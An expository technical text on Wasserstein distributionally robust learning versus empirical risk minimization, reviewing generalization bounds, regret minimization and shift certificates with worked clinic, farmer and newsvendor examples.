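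With a single parameter, the argument is short. The ERM estimate misses the best parameter by about $Y/\sqrt n$, where $Y$ is normal with mean zero. Adding a penalty or an adversary with a small radius $\rho$ shifts the estimate by a further $\rho K$, where $K$ is a constant. The true loss is flat at its minimum and curves upwards with second derivative $h$, so

$$\text{excess loss}\ \approx\ \frac h2\Big(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\rho K\Big)^2.$$

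The shift helps when $Y$ has the opposite sign and hurts when it has the same sign. The two cases are equally likely, so the cross term averages to zero, but the term $\tfrac h2\rho^2K^2$ remains.

If the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the robust method and ERM perform the same to leading order. If it shrinks more slowly, the robust model's excess loss is larger than ERM's by a factor that grows without bound. If it shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, the robust model's excess loss is higher on average and more variable. Lam states the conclusion as second-order stochastic dominance, which means that ERM is at least as good for anyone who dislikes excess loss and uncertainty about it. For type-1 Wasserstein balls and losses that are convex in the data, the theorem follows from the one for penalized models, because the robust problem is then equivalent to a penalized one.

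The two claims therefore conflict. The radius recommended under the profile method and Gao's bounds is of order $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the shift as large as the sampling error and raises the average excess loss. In the formula above, the average excess loss doubles if $\rho K$ equals the standard deviation of the sampling error. An analyst can avoid this increase by training with a smaller radius and using the larger one only for the bound.

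Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty can always reduce the average squared error of the coefficients. This is compatible with Lam's result because shrinking an estimate reduces its variance by too little to appear in the leading term. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5, the estimate has variance $1/n$, and excess loss is the squared error of the estimate. The table compares ERM with the best possible proportional shrinkage.

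| Sample size | ERM | Best shrinkage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.0714 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.00962 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000996 | 0.4% |

With ten observations, shrinkage removes more than a quarter of the excess loss, so the theorem does not apply to samples this small. The improvement almost disappears with a thousand observations. The best amount of shrinkage depends on the true coefficient, which an analyst would not know in practice, so the actual gain would be smaller than the table shows.

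A 0.4% gain is too small to matter in practice. Lam reaches the same practical conclusion by arguing that, in large samples, a fluctuation of larger order makes the gain negligible. That argument seems too strong, because the fluctuation averages zero and so leaves the gain in average performance intact. In this example, the best shrinkage also lowers the variance of the excess loss.

In this one-parameter example, the norm penalty that the robust method usually adds helps less than ridge regression. It moves the estimate towards zero by a roughly constant amount, which adds bias without reducing the variance when the true coefficient is far from zero. The penalty helps when the true coefficient is zero or close to it, because it then often sets the estimate to exactly zero.

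The theorem does not cover problems with many irrelevant features, because Lam keeps the number of parameters fixed. Lam acknowledges that the lasso can do well when there are many features and few of them matter. Some versions of Wasserstein robust learning share this benefit because of their equivalence to regularization. The theorem also leaves out problems that are not smooth, where ERM's excess loss may shrink only at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Lam gives an example of a robust method that does better on such problems, but it uses a divergence ball rather than a Wasserstein ball.

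The clinic with ten patients, or with 500 features of which five matter, thus has good reason to use robust training instead of plain ERM, and equally good reason to use the matching penalty.

### Guarantees at a fixed radius

Someone who expects a shift may want to keep the radius fixed as the sample grows, but this protection increases the error if no shift occurs. In the earlier regression with one feature, ERM had a coefficient of 2 and a mean squared error of 9. Suppose these values also hold under the source distribution. At a radius of 0.1, the robust coefficient is 1.70 and its expected error on new source data is 9.09. At a radius of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.27 and the error is about 12, a third higher than ERM's. More training data will not reduce this extra error if the radius stays fixed.

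Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study fixed radii with adversarial training in mind. They allow transport costs that earlier theory did not cover. Under one family of costs, the adversary can change an image without penalty up to a set distance, beyond which the penalty grows. For classification tasks only, they also cover an adversary that can both reweight the training points and move them. These variants had already improved robustness in experiments but had no statistical theory.

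Their bounds compare the lowest worst-case loss over the ball around the sample with the lowest over a ball of the same radius around the source. For losses between 0 and $b$, these differ by less than

$$2D_n+\varepsilon$$

in either given direction, with probability at least $1-\exp(-2\varepsilon^2n/b^2)$. The term $D_n$ measures how rich the set of models is, and under suitable conditions it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A second theorem shows that the model trained on the sample is close to the best one for the ball around the source. Since that ball contains the source itself, this also limits the model's loss on new source data, though the limit includes whatever the adversary can add.

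The bounds do not depend on the radius $\rho$, but Birrell and Shen point to an earlier bound that contains a factor of $\rho^{-(p-1)}$, which is 100 for type $p = 2$ and a radius of 0.01. Some other bounds for fixed radii do not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

The guarantees are still loose in absolute terms. Suppose a model has ten parameters that range over a set of diameter 4, its loss is between 0 and 1 and changes by at most one unit per unit change in the parameters, and the adversary can move every point by up to a fixed distance. With 10,000 training points, $2D_n$ is about 1.3, which exceeds the largest possible loss. Reducing $2D_n$ to 0.1 takes about 1.8 million points. Most of this looseness comes from the standard technique for bounding $D_n$, which would give a similar figure for ERM.

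The bound for the reweighting adversary also requires enough examples of every class. If a class makes up 1% of the source, its contribution to the probability that the bound fails stays above 5% until there are about 15,000 training points.

Birrell and Shen conclude that robust training does not weaken the statistical bounds much. This is reassuring for guarantee (a), low loss on new data from the source, but it does not show that robust training has an advantage. A clinic that wants only this guarantee can get it more simply by testing the finished model on 1,000 patients whose records were not used for training. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true loss at most 0.039 above the average on those patients, with 95% confidence. This margin is the same for a robust model, a ridge model and plain ERM, regardless of the number of parameters.

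## What has been proved about performance after a shift?

In the previous section's regression example, training with a fixed radius raised the model's error on new data from the source. The theorems in this section concern what benefit this training has if the data shift. Throughout, $D=W_1(P_S,P_T)$ is the distance between source and target.

### Worst-case loss around the source

In *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, Lee and Raginsky (2017) centre the ball on the source distribution instead of the sample. Let $U_\rho(\theta)$ be a model's worst-case loss over all distributions within $\rho$ of $P_S$. They ask how close robust training on a sample comes to the lowest possible $U_\rho$. They assume that the data space has a finite diameter, that losses lie between 0 and $M$, and that every model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then, with probability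 at least $1-\delta$,

$$U_\rho(\hat\theta)-\min_\theta U_\rho(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{48\,C}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{\,p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $C$ measures how rich the set of models is. For type 1 the radius drops out. If $C$, $L$, $M$ and the diameter all equal 1, the right-hand side is about $100/\sqrt n$ at 95% confidence. That is 1 with 10,000 training points, which says nothing about a loss between 0 and 1, and 0.1 with a million.

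For higher types, the factor of $\rho^{-(p-1)}$ from the previous section makes the bound grow without limit as the radius shrinks. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticizes an earlier version of the bound for the same behaviour and adds that a version without the radius does not reduce to the usual ERM bound at radius zero.

Lee and Raginsky also show that ERM's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most ERM's ordinary excess loss plus $L\rho$. More data do not remove the $L\rho$ term, so robust training can still improve on ERM here, but with plenty of data it can do so by at most $L\rho$.

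They also connect the worst case to a particular target. For any target in the ball, a model's loss there is at most $2L\rho$ below its worst-case loss. The robust model's excess loss on the target is therefore at most $2L\rho$ plus the statistical error, which is a guarantee of type (c). But a short calculation gives the same bound for ERM. On the source, the ERM model's loss is no higher than that of the target's best model, up to sampling error. Moving to the target raises the ERM model's loss by at most $L\rho$ and lowers the other model's loss by at most $L\rho$.

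Lee and Raginsky apply their theory to cases where an unknown transformation changes the features, as a new scanner might, but preserves how labels depend on the original ones. An estimate of the distance between the two feature distributions, made from unlabelled records, can then serve as the radius. That distance is hard to estimate when there are many features. By the earlier cube-counting argument, if each patient has nine features that are independent uniform numbers, two samples of 1,000 patients would be about 0.15 or more apart on average even if both came from the same clinic.

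An and Gao (2021) studied robust training with piecewise smooth losses. Li and colleagues list that paper among the results for radii that do not shrink, but Azizian and colleagues point out that its bounds contain error terms that vanish only as the radius goes to zero. If the radius is large enough to cover a real shift, those terms remain no matter how much data the clinic collects.

### A radius larger than the sampling error

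If the sample lies within $\rho_n$ of the source, then by the triangle inequality the ball of radius $\rho$ around the sample contains every distribution within $\rho-\rho_n$ of the source. Part of the radius therefore covers sampling error, and the rest covers shift. But $\rho_n$ is the coverage radius from the previous section, which shrinks slowly with sample size in high dimensions.

Azizian and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion with a $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. With high probability, the worst-case loss around the sample is an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution $Q$ with

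$$W_2(P_S,Q)\ \le\ \sqrt{\rho(\rho-\rho_n)}.$$

Suppose $\rho_n$ is 0.1 for some data set, and so 0.01 with a hundred times as much data.

| Radius | Shift covered, $\rho_n=0.1$ | Shift covered, $\rho_n=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

A radius barely above the sampling error covers almost no shift. If the radius stays fixed as the sample grows, the sampling error shrinks and nearly all of the radius is left to cover shift. A radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as in Gao's bounds for unshifted data, can cover only shifts that also shrink to zero.

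The proof avoids measuring how far the sample is from the source. It uses the price $\gamma$ from the certificate in the first section and the highest loss net of that price, $\phi_\gamma$. Suppose the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the sample falls short of its average under the source by at most $e$. Then, with the radius in units of transport cost,

$$\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\ \ge\ \gamma\Big(\rho-\frac e\gamma\Big)+\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)].$$

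The error therefore has the same effect as cutting the radius by $e/\gamma$. Since $e$ is an error in averages of losses, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. The argument fails if the optimal multiplier on the transport constraint is close to zero. This happens when the adversary has already moved nearly all the mass to where the loss is highest and would gain almost nothing from a larger radius, so the theorem sets an upper limit on the radius as well as a lower one.

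Azizian and colleagues assume a bounded, convex data space, Euclidean type-2 distance and losses with two well-behaved derivatives, which excludes networks with piecewise linear activations. They also exclude models whose loss is flat everywhere the source has data. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops most of these conditions. It allows any continuous loss and any continuous transport cost that is positive between different points. The transport cost of changing a label can be finite, so the margin can cover changes in class proportions. The data space must still be bounded, and the set of models must not be too rich.

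Le and Malick prove that the worst-case loss around the sample is at least the worst-case loss around the source at a radius smaller by $\alpha/\sqrt n$. Their formula for $\alpha$ gives large values. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the richness of the model set and the lower limit on the dual multiplier are both 1, then $\alpha$ is about 293 at 95% confidence. Reducing $\alpha/\sqrt n$ to 0.1 then takes about 8.6 million training points. The proof does establish a margin, but its proven size is useful only for very large samples, although Le and Malick acknowledge that sharper constants are possible for specific models.

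Both papers prove their bounds for every model in the set at once, including the ERM model. Like the earlier certificates, the margin therefore does not depend on how the clinic trained its model.

### Excess loss on a given target

Li and colleagues prove bounds of type (c), on excess loss under a given target. They compare ERM, type-1 Wasserstein robust learning and robust satisficing, a method Long and co-authors proposed in 2023.

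In robust satisficing, the user sets an acceptable loss $\tau$ instead of a radius. Li and colleagues put it at the lowest training loss plus a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The method then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\qquad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

The number $k$, called the fragility, limits how quickly the loss can rise above $\tau$ as the data move away from the sample. This constraint applies at every distance, not just within a ball.

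Let $J_S$ and $J_T$ be the lowest expected losses that any model in the set achieves on the source and on the target, and let $\theta_S$ be the model that achieves $J_S$. Under assumptions similar to Lee and Raginsky's, the excess loss on the target is with high probability at most the following, where $s_n$ is a statistical error of order $1/\sqrt n$ that differs between methods.

| Method | Shift term | Penalty | Remaining terms |
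|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L\,D$ | 0 | $J_S-J_T+s_n$ |
| Robust learning, radius $\rho$ | $L\max(0,D-\rho)$ | $U_\rho(\theta_S)-J_S$ | $J_S-J_T+s_n$ |
| Robust satisficing | $k\,D$ | $\varepsilon$ | $J_S-J_T+s_n$ |

For ERM, the shift term is at most $L$ times the distance $D$ between source and target. Robust learning replaces $D$ with the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball. For type 1, this distance is $D-\rho$ when the target lies outside the ball of radius $\rho$, because the ball contains a mixture of source and target that puts weight $\rho/D$ on the target. Robust satisficing keeps the full distance $D$ but multiplies it by $k$, which is never larger than $L$.

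In robust learning, the penalty is how much an adversary with radius $\rho$ can raise the loss of the source-optimal model. In robust satisficing, the penalty is the extra training loss that the user agreed to accept.

The term $J_S-J_T$ is the same for all three methods. It is negative when every model has a higher loss on the target than on the source. If the best achievable loss is 0.30 on the source and 0.40 on the target, then 0.10 of any rise in loss is unavoidable and does not count as excess.

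The statistical errors of ERM and robust satisficing shrink at the same rate but have different constants. If the loss ceiling, the Lipschitz constant, the diameter and the richness of the set all equal 1, the error at 10,000 training points is about 0.27 for ERM and 0.99 for robust satisficing.

Li and colleagues observe that earlier robust bounds only got worse as the radius grew, which gave no reason to choose a positive radius. In their own bounds, a larger radius lowers the shift term and raises the penalty. The sum of the two does not increase up to $\rho=D$ and does not decrease after it. It is therefore minimized at the true shift distance $D$, which makes $D$ the natural choice of radius.

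### One training value

Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with an example in which each data point is a single number $z$, which always equals 1 in the source. The model is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is $|1-xz|$. ERM gives $x=1$, which has zero loss on the source.

An adversary with radius $\rho$ moves $z$ downwards, which raises the loss by $x$ per unit of distance. The worst-case loss is therefore

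$$1-x+\rho x\;=\;1-(1-\rho)x.$$

For any radius below 1, the minimum is at $x=1$, so robust training returns exactly the ERM model. For any radius above 1, the minimum jumps to $x=0$, a model that ignores the data.

Robust satisficing picks $x=1-\varepsilon$, with fragility $1-\varepsilon$. At a radius of exactly 1, the worst-case loss is 1 for every $x$, so all the satisficing models are robust solutions at that one radius. The example is therefore consistent with a result by Wang and co-authors (2025), whom Li and colleagues cite for the claim that the two methods have the same family of solutions when the objective is convex.

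The next table gives the excess loss when the target puts $z$ at a different value, with a tolerance of 0.6 for robust satisficing. The last column is the robust bound at radius 0.5.

| Target value of $z$ | ERM, and robust for $\rho<1$ | Robust satisficing | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

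Li and colleagues prove that the ERM bound is exact in this example, so the robust bound is never lower, and it is higher when the shift is smaller than the radius. For each unit of distance that the ball covers, the robust bound adds a unit of penalty, because the source-optimal model is also the steepest in the set.

Robust satisficing does much better at $z=2$ and $z=3$, where the lower coefficient happens to suit the target. But it loses 0.6 when there is no shift and also does worse than ERM at 0.5.

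### Do the bounds favour robust training?

In other problems, the leading terms of the robust bound can be lower than those of the ERM bound. Suppose the steepest model in the set has a slope of 2, but the loss of the source-optimal model rises by at most 1 per unit of distance. Suppose also that the shift distance is 0.1, $J_S=0.30$ and $J_T=0.25$. Apart from statistical error, the ERM bound is then $2\times0.1+0.05=0.25$, and the robust bound at radius 0.1 is $0+0.1+0.05=0.15$.

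Li and colleagues read such differences as a potential advantage of robust methods. But the penalty in the robust bound belongs to $\theta_S$, the model that ERM is trying to find. The comparison that follows is a deduction from their definitions and not one of their theorems. When $\rho=D$, the target lies in the ball around the source, so by the definition of a worst case

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(\theta_S;z)]-J_T\ \le\ U_D(\theta_S)-J_T\;=\;\big[U_D(\theta_S)-J_S\big]+\big[J_S-J_T\big].$$

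The right-hand side is the robust bound without its statistical error. In the example, the source-optimal model therefore satisfies the same limit of 0.15, even though it is trained without an adversary. This also holds at smaller radii once the leftover shift term $L(D-\rho)$ is included.

ERM on a finite sample only approximates $\theta_S$, but Li and colleagues assume, for a later result, that the source loss curves upwards around its minimum and that small changes in the parameters change the loss only slightly. Under those conditions ERM converges to $\theta_S$, so the limit for $\theta_S$ also holds for ERM, up to an error that vanishes with more data. The lower number thus reflects a cruder analysis of ERM, which used the slope of the steepest model in the set instead of the slope of ERM's own model. It is not evidence that the robust model does better on the target.

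### Where an advantage can come from

The proof of the robust bound uses the fact that the robust model's worst-case loss is no higher than the source-optimal model's, then drops the difference between the two losses. Any worst-case advantage of the robust model lies in that difference, so the bound omits the improvement that robust training is meant to provide.

Suppose a clinic can choose between two models. Model A has a source loss of 0.30, and its loss can rise by 2 per unit of distance. Model B has a source loss of 0.35, and its loss can rise by 1 per unit.

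| Shift distance | Worst case, A | Worst case, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

ERM picks A, while robust training picks B at any radius above 0.05. At a distance of 0.1, choosing B lowers the worst-case loss by 0.05, although under the robust bound B's loss could still be as high as 0.50. If the shift leaves both losses unchanged, the clinic's loss is 0.05 higher with B than with A.

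Most shifts are neither harmless nor the worst possible. Suppose a shift of 0.1 does the same fraction $s$ of its maximum damage to both models. A's loss is then $0.30+0.2s$ and B's is $0.35+0.1s$, so B is better only if the shift does more than half of its maximum damage. At a distance of 0.2, B is better if the shift does more than a quarter. The case for robust training therefore depends on how close real shifts come to doing the maximum damage, and no theorem about the ball can establish that. Training with a penalty of the same weight on the slope would also have selected B.

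Lee and Raginsky give a similar example where the choice of penalty matters. The source is uniform between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 10, from 1 upwards. ERM always picks the second. At a type-1 radius of 0.02, an adversary can move the top fifth of the mass to 1, which raises the second model's average loss to 2, so robust training picks the first. Lee and Raginsky call the radius an "exploratory budget" because it lets training account for places where the sample has no data.

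A gradient penalty would not reflect the danger of a shift, because the second model's loss is flat at every training point. A Lipschitz penalty would rule that model out at any positive weight, because its loss jumps. Unlike either penalty, robust training with unlimited data rules the model out only when the radius exceeds 0.005, which is when a shift of the stated size could make it the worse choice.

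Robust satisficing also finds the trade-off between A and B. With a tolerance of 0.05, it picks B, and the leading terms of its bound are $0.05+D$, compared with $2D$ for A. Unlike the robust bound, this bound uses the slope of the model the method chose.

Li and colleagues compare the two methods for a user who knows the distance of the shift but not its direction. They set the radius to that distance and the threshold $\tau$ to the ERM model's worst-case loss at that distance. They conclude that this case favours robust learning because its bound is lower. In the example with $D=0.1$, the threshold is 0.50, so the tolerance is 0.20. If the slopes hold at every distance, the leading terms (without the common $J_S-J_T$) are 0.20 for robust learning and 0.30 for robust satisficing. However, both methods pick B, so the lower bound does not come from a better model.

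Li and colleagues find that if the user knows the direction of the shift but has to guess the distance, robust satisficing can have the smaller bound when the guess is much too small. With $L=2$ and $k=1$, a guess of at most half the true distance is small enough. When the guess is right or too large, the theory does not settle the comparison. When they applied the methods to stocking a network of locations, robust satisficing had lower total costs if early orders were cheap and the planner had badly underestimated the rise in demand. Its advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the planner had overestimated the rise.

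### Minimizing regret instead of loss

Robust learning minimizes the worst-case loss, but Li and colleagues judge it by excess loss. Someone who wants low excess loss wherever the target lies in the ball could minimize that directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta';z)]\Big\}.$$

The quantity in braces is the regret of choosing $\theta$ when the data come from $Q$. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) prove that the ERM model is exactly optimal for this problem at every radius, for strictly convex quadratic losses and any type $p\ge2$.

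A farmer has to decide how many hectares to plant before the price is known. Planting $\theta$ hectares at price $z$ earns $z\theta-\theta^2/2$. The average price in the sample is 10, and a type-2 ball of radius 2 allows averages between 8 and 12. Using ERM, the farmer plants 10 hectares. Using the robust method, the farmer plants 8, the best choice for the lowest average price in the ball.

| Average price | Profit, ERM (10 ha) | Profit, robust (8 ha) | Best possible |
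|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 12 | 70 | 64 | 72 |

The robust choice earns 2 more than ERM at the low price and 6 less at the high one. Its worst regret is 8, compared with 2 for ERM. Because prices can move equally far in either direction, choosing anything other than 10 hectares raises the worst regret at every radius.

The worst-case loss also depends on costs that the decision does not affect. If the farmer had to pay a tax of $z^2/2$ however much he planted, his loss would become $(\theta-z)^2/2$, and the robust method would plant 10 hectares after all. The tax changes which prices are bad for him but not which decision is best at any given price, so it leaves his regret unchanged.

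The theorem does not extend to linear regression with features that can move, because the coefficient multiplies the quantity that shifts. Suppose there is one training record, with feature and outcome both equal to 1, and a radius of 2. ERM fits a coefficient of 1. If the feature moves to 3, that coefficient has a squared error of 4 and a coefficient of 1/3 has none, so ERM's regret is 4. A coefficient of 0 never has a regret above 1.

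Fiechtner and Blanchet show that for smooth losses with a unique ERM solution, ERM is still nearly optimal at small radii. The regret-minimizing model differs from the ERM solution by an amount that shrinks faster than the radius, while the robust model typically differs from it in proportion to the radius. When several models tie for the lowest training loss, minimizing regret chooses among them.

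The choice between A and B also depends on the criterion. Suppose a shift can change the difference between their losses by up to $c$ in either direction. B's worst regret is then $c+0.05$, while A's is $c-0.05$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than 0.05. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore selects A at every distance, while minimizing worst-case loss selects B at distances beyond 0.05. A hospital that must keep its expected loss below a fixed limit has reason to choose B. A is the better choice if the hospital will compare its model with the best one it could have used, and in smooth problems with small shifts it then has little need to train against worst-case shifts.

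Minimizing worst-case regret and ERM can lead to substantially different decisions when the loss has kinks or the radius is large. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider a newsvendor who buys papers for 0.10 and sells them for 2, with demand averaging 100 and a standard deviation of 10. With 1,000 simulated demands, ERM gives an order of about 117 papers, and the robust method with a type-2 radius of 10 gives about 112. The ERM order earns more under most of the normal demand distributions in the ball, and where it earns less, the gap is much smaller. An unsold paper costs 0.10 and a missed sale costs 1.90, so guarding against low demand protects the newsvendor from the cheaper mistake. Under the regret criterion, a larger radius can justify a larger order when margins are this wide, but it makes the order smaller when margins are thin.

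Minimizing worst-case regret is computationally harder than minimizing worst-case loss. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, for losses that are a maximum of affine functions, even evaluating the worst-case regret of a given decision is NP-hard, although the worst-case loss remains tractable. They offer exact algorithms for moderate-sized problems and a convex approximation, which stayed close to the exact answer wherever they could compute both.

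## How large a shift can be certified before the bound says nothing?

A certificate is useful only if it is lower than the loss the clinic could guarantee without a model. Predicting a 50% chance of diabetes for every patient gives a log loss of $\log2\approx0.693$ under any distribution. The certificate in the running example, $0.30+2r$, passes 0.693 at a radius of about 0.197. With a standard deviation of 15 years, that radius corresponds to about 3 years of age.

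When one class is rare, the bound stops being informative at a smaller radius. If labels are fixed, the class proportions cannot change, so predicting the overall rate for everybody gives the same loss after any shift. If 5% of coughs are influenza, that log loss is 0.199. For a model with a training loss of 0.10 and a dual norm of 2, the bound exceeds this at a radius of 0.05, where it is 0.10 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20.

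A model can still do well when its bound is above the bar. If every patient in the running example moves by 0.2 in the most harmful direction, the loss rises to 0.42, while the type-1 bound is 0.70. The limit changes with the Wasserstein type and with whether we measure loss or error rate. The table shows the radius at which the exact worst case is no better than guessing, when every margin is 1.05 and the dual norm is 2.

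| Type | Log loss reaches 0.693 | Error rate reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ∞ | 0.53 | 0.53 |

At a radius of 0.53, the adversary can move every patient to the decision boundary. Even this most favourable limit corresponds to a shift of 8 years in age and half a standard deviation in weight.

### Many features

Small shifts in many features add up to a large total shift. Suppose a model has 100 standardized features, a training loss of 0.30 and coefficients with a Euclidean norm of 2. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each feature has a Euclidean size of $\sqrt{100\times0.3^2}=3$. The bound is then $0.30+2\times3=6.30$, which is nine times the loss of a constant guess.

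The bound is so high because it covers a coordinated shift that few real causes would produce. To come close to 6.30, the adversary has to move patients with diabetes and patients without it in opposite directions, whereas a recalibrated instrument moves both groups the same way. Suppose the classes are equally common and every margin is 1.05. If the instrument's shift lines up perfectly with the coefficients, every score changes by 6, which raises the loss for one class and lowers it for the other, and the average loss is 2.48. If the directions of the 100 shifts are unrelated to the coefficients, the scores typically change by about 0.6 and the average loss is about 0.33.

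For this model, the bound passes 0.693 once each feature shifts by 0.02 standard deviations, which for age is three and a half months. Sampling error alone can be larger than that. With 1,000 patients and 100 independent features, the sample means miss the true means by about $\sqrt{100/1000}\approx0.32$ in Euclidean distance, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means. The clinic's own patient population therefore usually lies outside the largest ball for which the bound is informative.

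### Retraining at a larger radius

Robust training at a larger radius shrinks the coefficients, so the bound rises more slowly with distance. But at some radius the coefficients reach zero. Take a logistic model without an intercept, and let

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i$$

be the average of label times features. The logistic loss is convex, so it lies above its tangent at zero, which means $L(m)\ge\log2-m/2$. Averaging over the training points and adding the type-1 penalty gives

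$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(y_i\theta^\top x_i)+\rho\|\theta\|_*\ \ge\ \log2-\tfrac12\theta^\top g+\rho\|\theta\|_*\ \ge\ \log2+\big(\rho-\tfrac12\|g\|\big)\|\theta\|_*.$$

The last step uses $\theta^\top g\le\|\theta\|_*\|g\|$. If $\rho\ge\tfrac12\|g\|$, the right-hand side is at least $\log2$, which $\theta=0$ attains. If $\rho$ is smaller, a short step from zero in the direction that best matches $g$ lowers the objective, because the tangent is accurate near zero. The robust solution is therefore zero exactly when $\rho\ge\tfrac12\|g\|$.

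In the earlier example with one feature, the feature had the same sign as the label for 80% of patients, so $g=0.8-0.2=0.6$ and the limit is 0.3. At a radius of 0.25, just below the limit, the coefficient is 0.20. The model gives every patient a 45% or 55% chance of disease, and its bound is 0.688.

Robust training minimizes the bound, so beyond this limit no coefficients give an informative type-1 certificate for the log loss. When the two classes are equally common, $g$ is half the difference between the class means, and the limit is a quarter of the distance between those means. For example, patients with diabetes might be on average one standard deviation older and 0.6 standard deviations heavier than patients without it. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, the limit is then 0.25 standard deviations.

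Adding an intercept changes the limit to $p(1-p)$ times the distance between the class means, where $p$ is the share of patients with the disease. The factor $p(1-p)$ is still a quarter when the classes are balanced, but it is less than a twentieth when 5% of patients with a cough have influenza.

With types 2 and ∞, the limit without an intercept is $\|g\|$, twice as large. The coefficients are zero from that radius on because shifting every training point by $-y_ig$, a distance of $\|g\|$, makes the average of label times features zero. By convexity, no coefficients can then achieve an expected loss below $\log2$. With balanced classes, this shift makes the class means coincide. A sharper proof could not extend the certificate, because the ball contains this shifted distribution, on which no coefficients do better than zero.

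### Class proportions and subgroups

With fixed labels, no radius covers a change in class proportions. With a finite label cost $\kappa$, a finite radius can cover such a change, but it may need to be large. Suppose the share of patients with diabetes rises by 15 percentage points, while the distribution of features stays the same among patients with diabetes and among those without it. The transport plan has to give the extra patients the features of diabetes as well as the label. If the distance between two records is the feature distance plus the label cost, the transport cost is at least $0.15(\kappa+D)$, where $D$ is the distance between the class means.

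With $D=1$ and a label cost of $\kappa=0.25$, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.19 to contain the shift. In the running example, the worst-case loss at this label cost was already 0.72 at radius 0.1, so the certificate is uninformative before the ball reaches the required size.

Subgroups raise a similar problem. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's patients come from a nursing home. They are 2 standard deviations (30 years) older than the others but just as likely to have diabetes, so labels don't add to the distance. If the nursing home's share rises to 50%, the optimal transport plan moves 40% of the total mass from the other patients to the nursing home group. The type-1 distance is $0.4\times2=0.8$, and the bound in the running example is $0.30+2\times0.8=1.90$.

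The real effect may be far smaller. If the model's loss is 0.60 in the nursing home and 0.267 elsewhere, its overall loss rises from 0.30 to 0.43.

The bound is much higher because a ball of radius 0.8 includes every other shift of that size. It allows all patients to become 12 years older and 0.8 standard deviations heavier. It also allows patients with diabetes to become younger and lighter while everyone else becomes older and heavier. Or 40% of patients could move 2 standard deviations in a direction where the clinic has never seen anyone. Retraining at this radius would set every coefficient to zero unless the class means were more than 3.2 standard deviations apart.

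The type-1 bound stays below 0.693 only if the nursing-home patients are at most 7 years older than the rest. If each group is tightly clustered, the type-2 distance is about $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$ times the age gap between the groups, so the table's limit of 0.53 allows a gap of about 12 years.

### Certificates for neural networks

The general upper bound of Chu and colleagues, which is the training loss plus the radius times a Lipschitz constant, also applies to neural networks. But *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that this constant becomes extremely large for deep networks, so a useful bound has to be derived another way.

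To certify a network, Sinha and colleagues fix a penalty $\gamma$ on transport cost instead of fixing the radius. They then minimize the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the training points, where $\phi_\gamma$ is the maximum, over perturbations of a point, of the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost. At each step, gradient ascent finds the perturbation that maximizes this penalized loss, and the network's parameters are then updated to reduce the loss at the perturbed point. The average transport cost of the perturbations is the radius that corresponds to $\gamma$, and the certificate is tightest at that radius.

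The penalty $\gamma$ has to be high because the certificate is valid only if the search finds the true maximum. If it stops at a lower peak, the computed $\phi_\gamma$ is too small and the bound may be false. Suppose the gradient of the loss has norm 1 at a training point and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the transport cost is half the squared distance. For $\gamma>10$, the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost has only one peak, and gradient ascent finds it. At $\gamma=20$, that peak is at most $1/(20-10)=0.1$ away from the training point. Below 10, there may be several peaks. A network whose gradients change quickly therefore needs a high penalty, which keeps the perturbations small.

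The argument also requires a smooth network. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, so they use ELU, a smooth alternative. Their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

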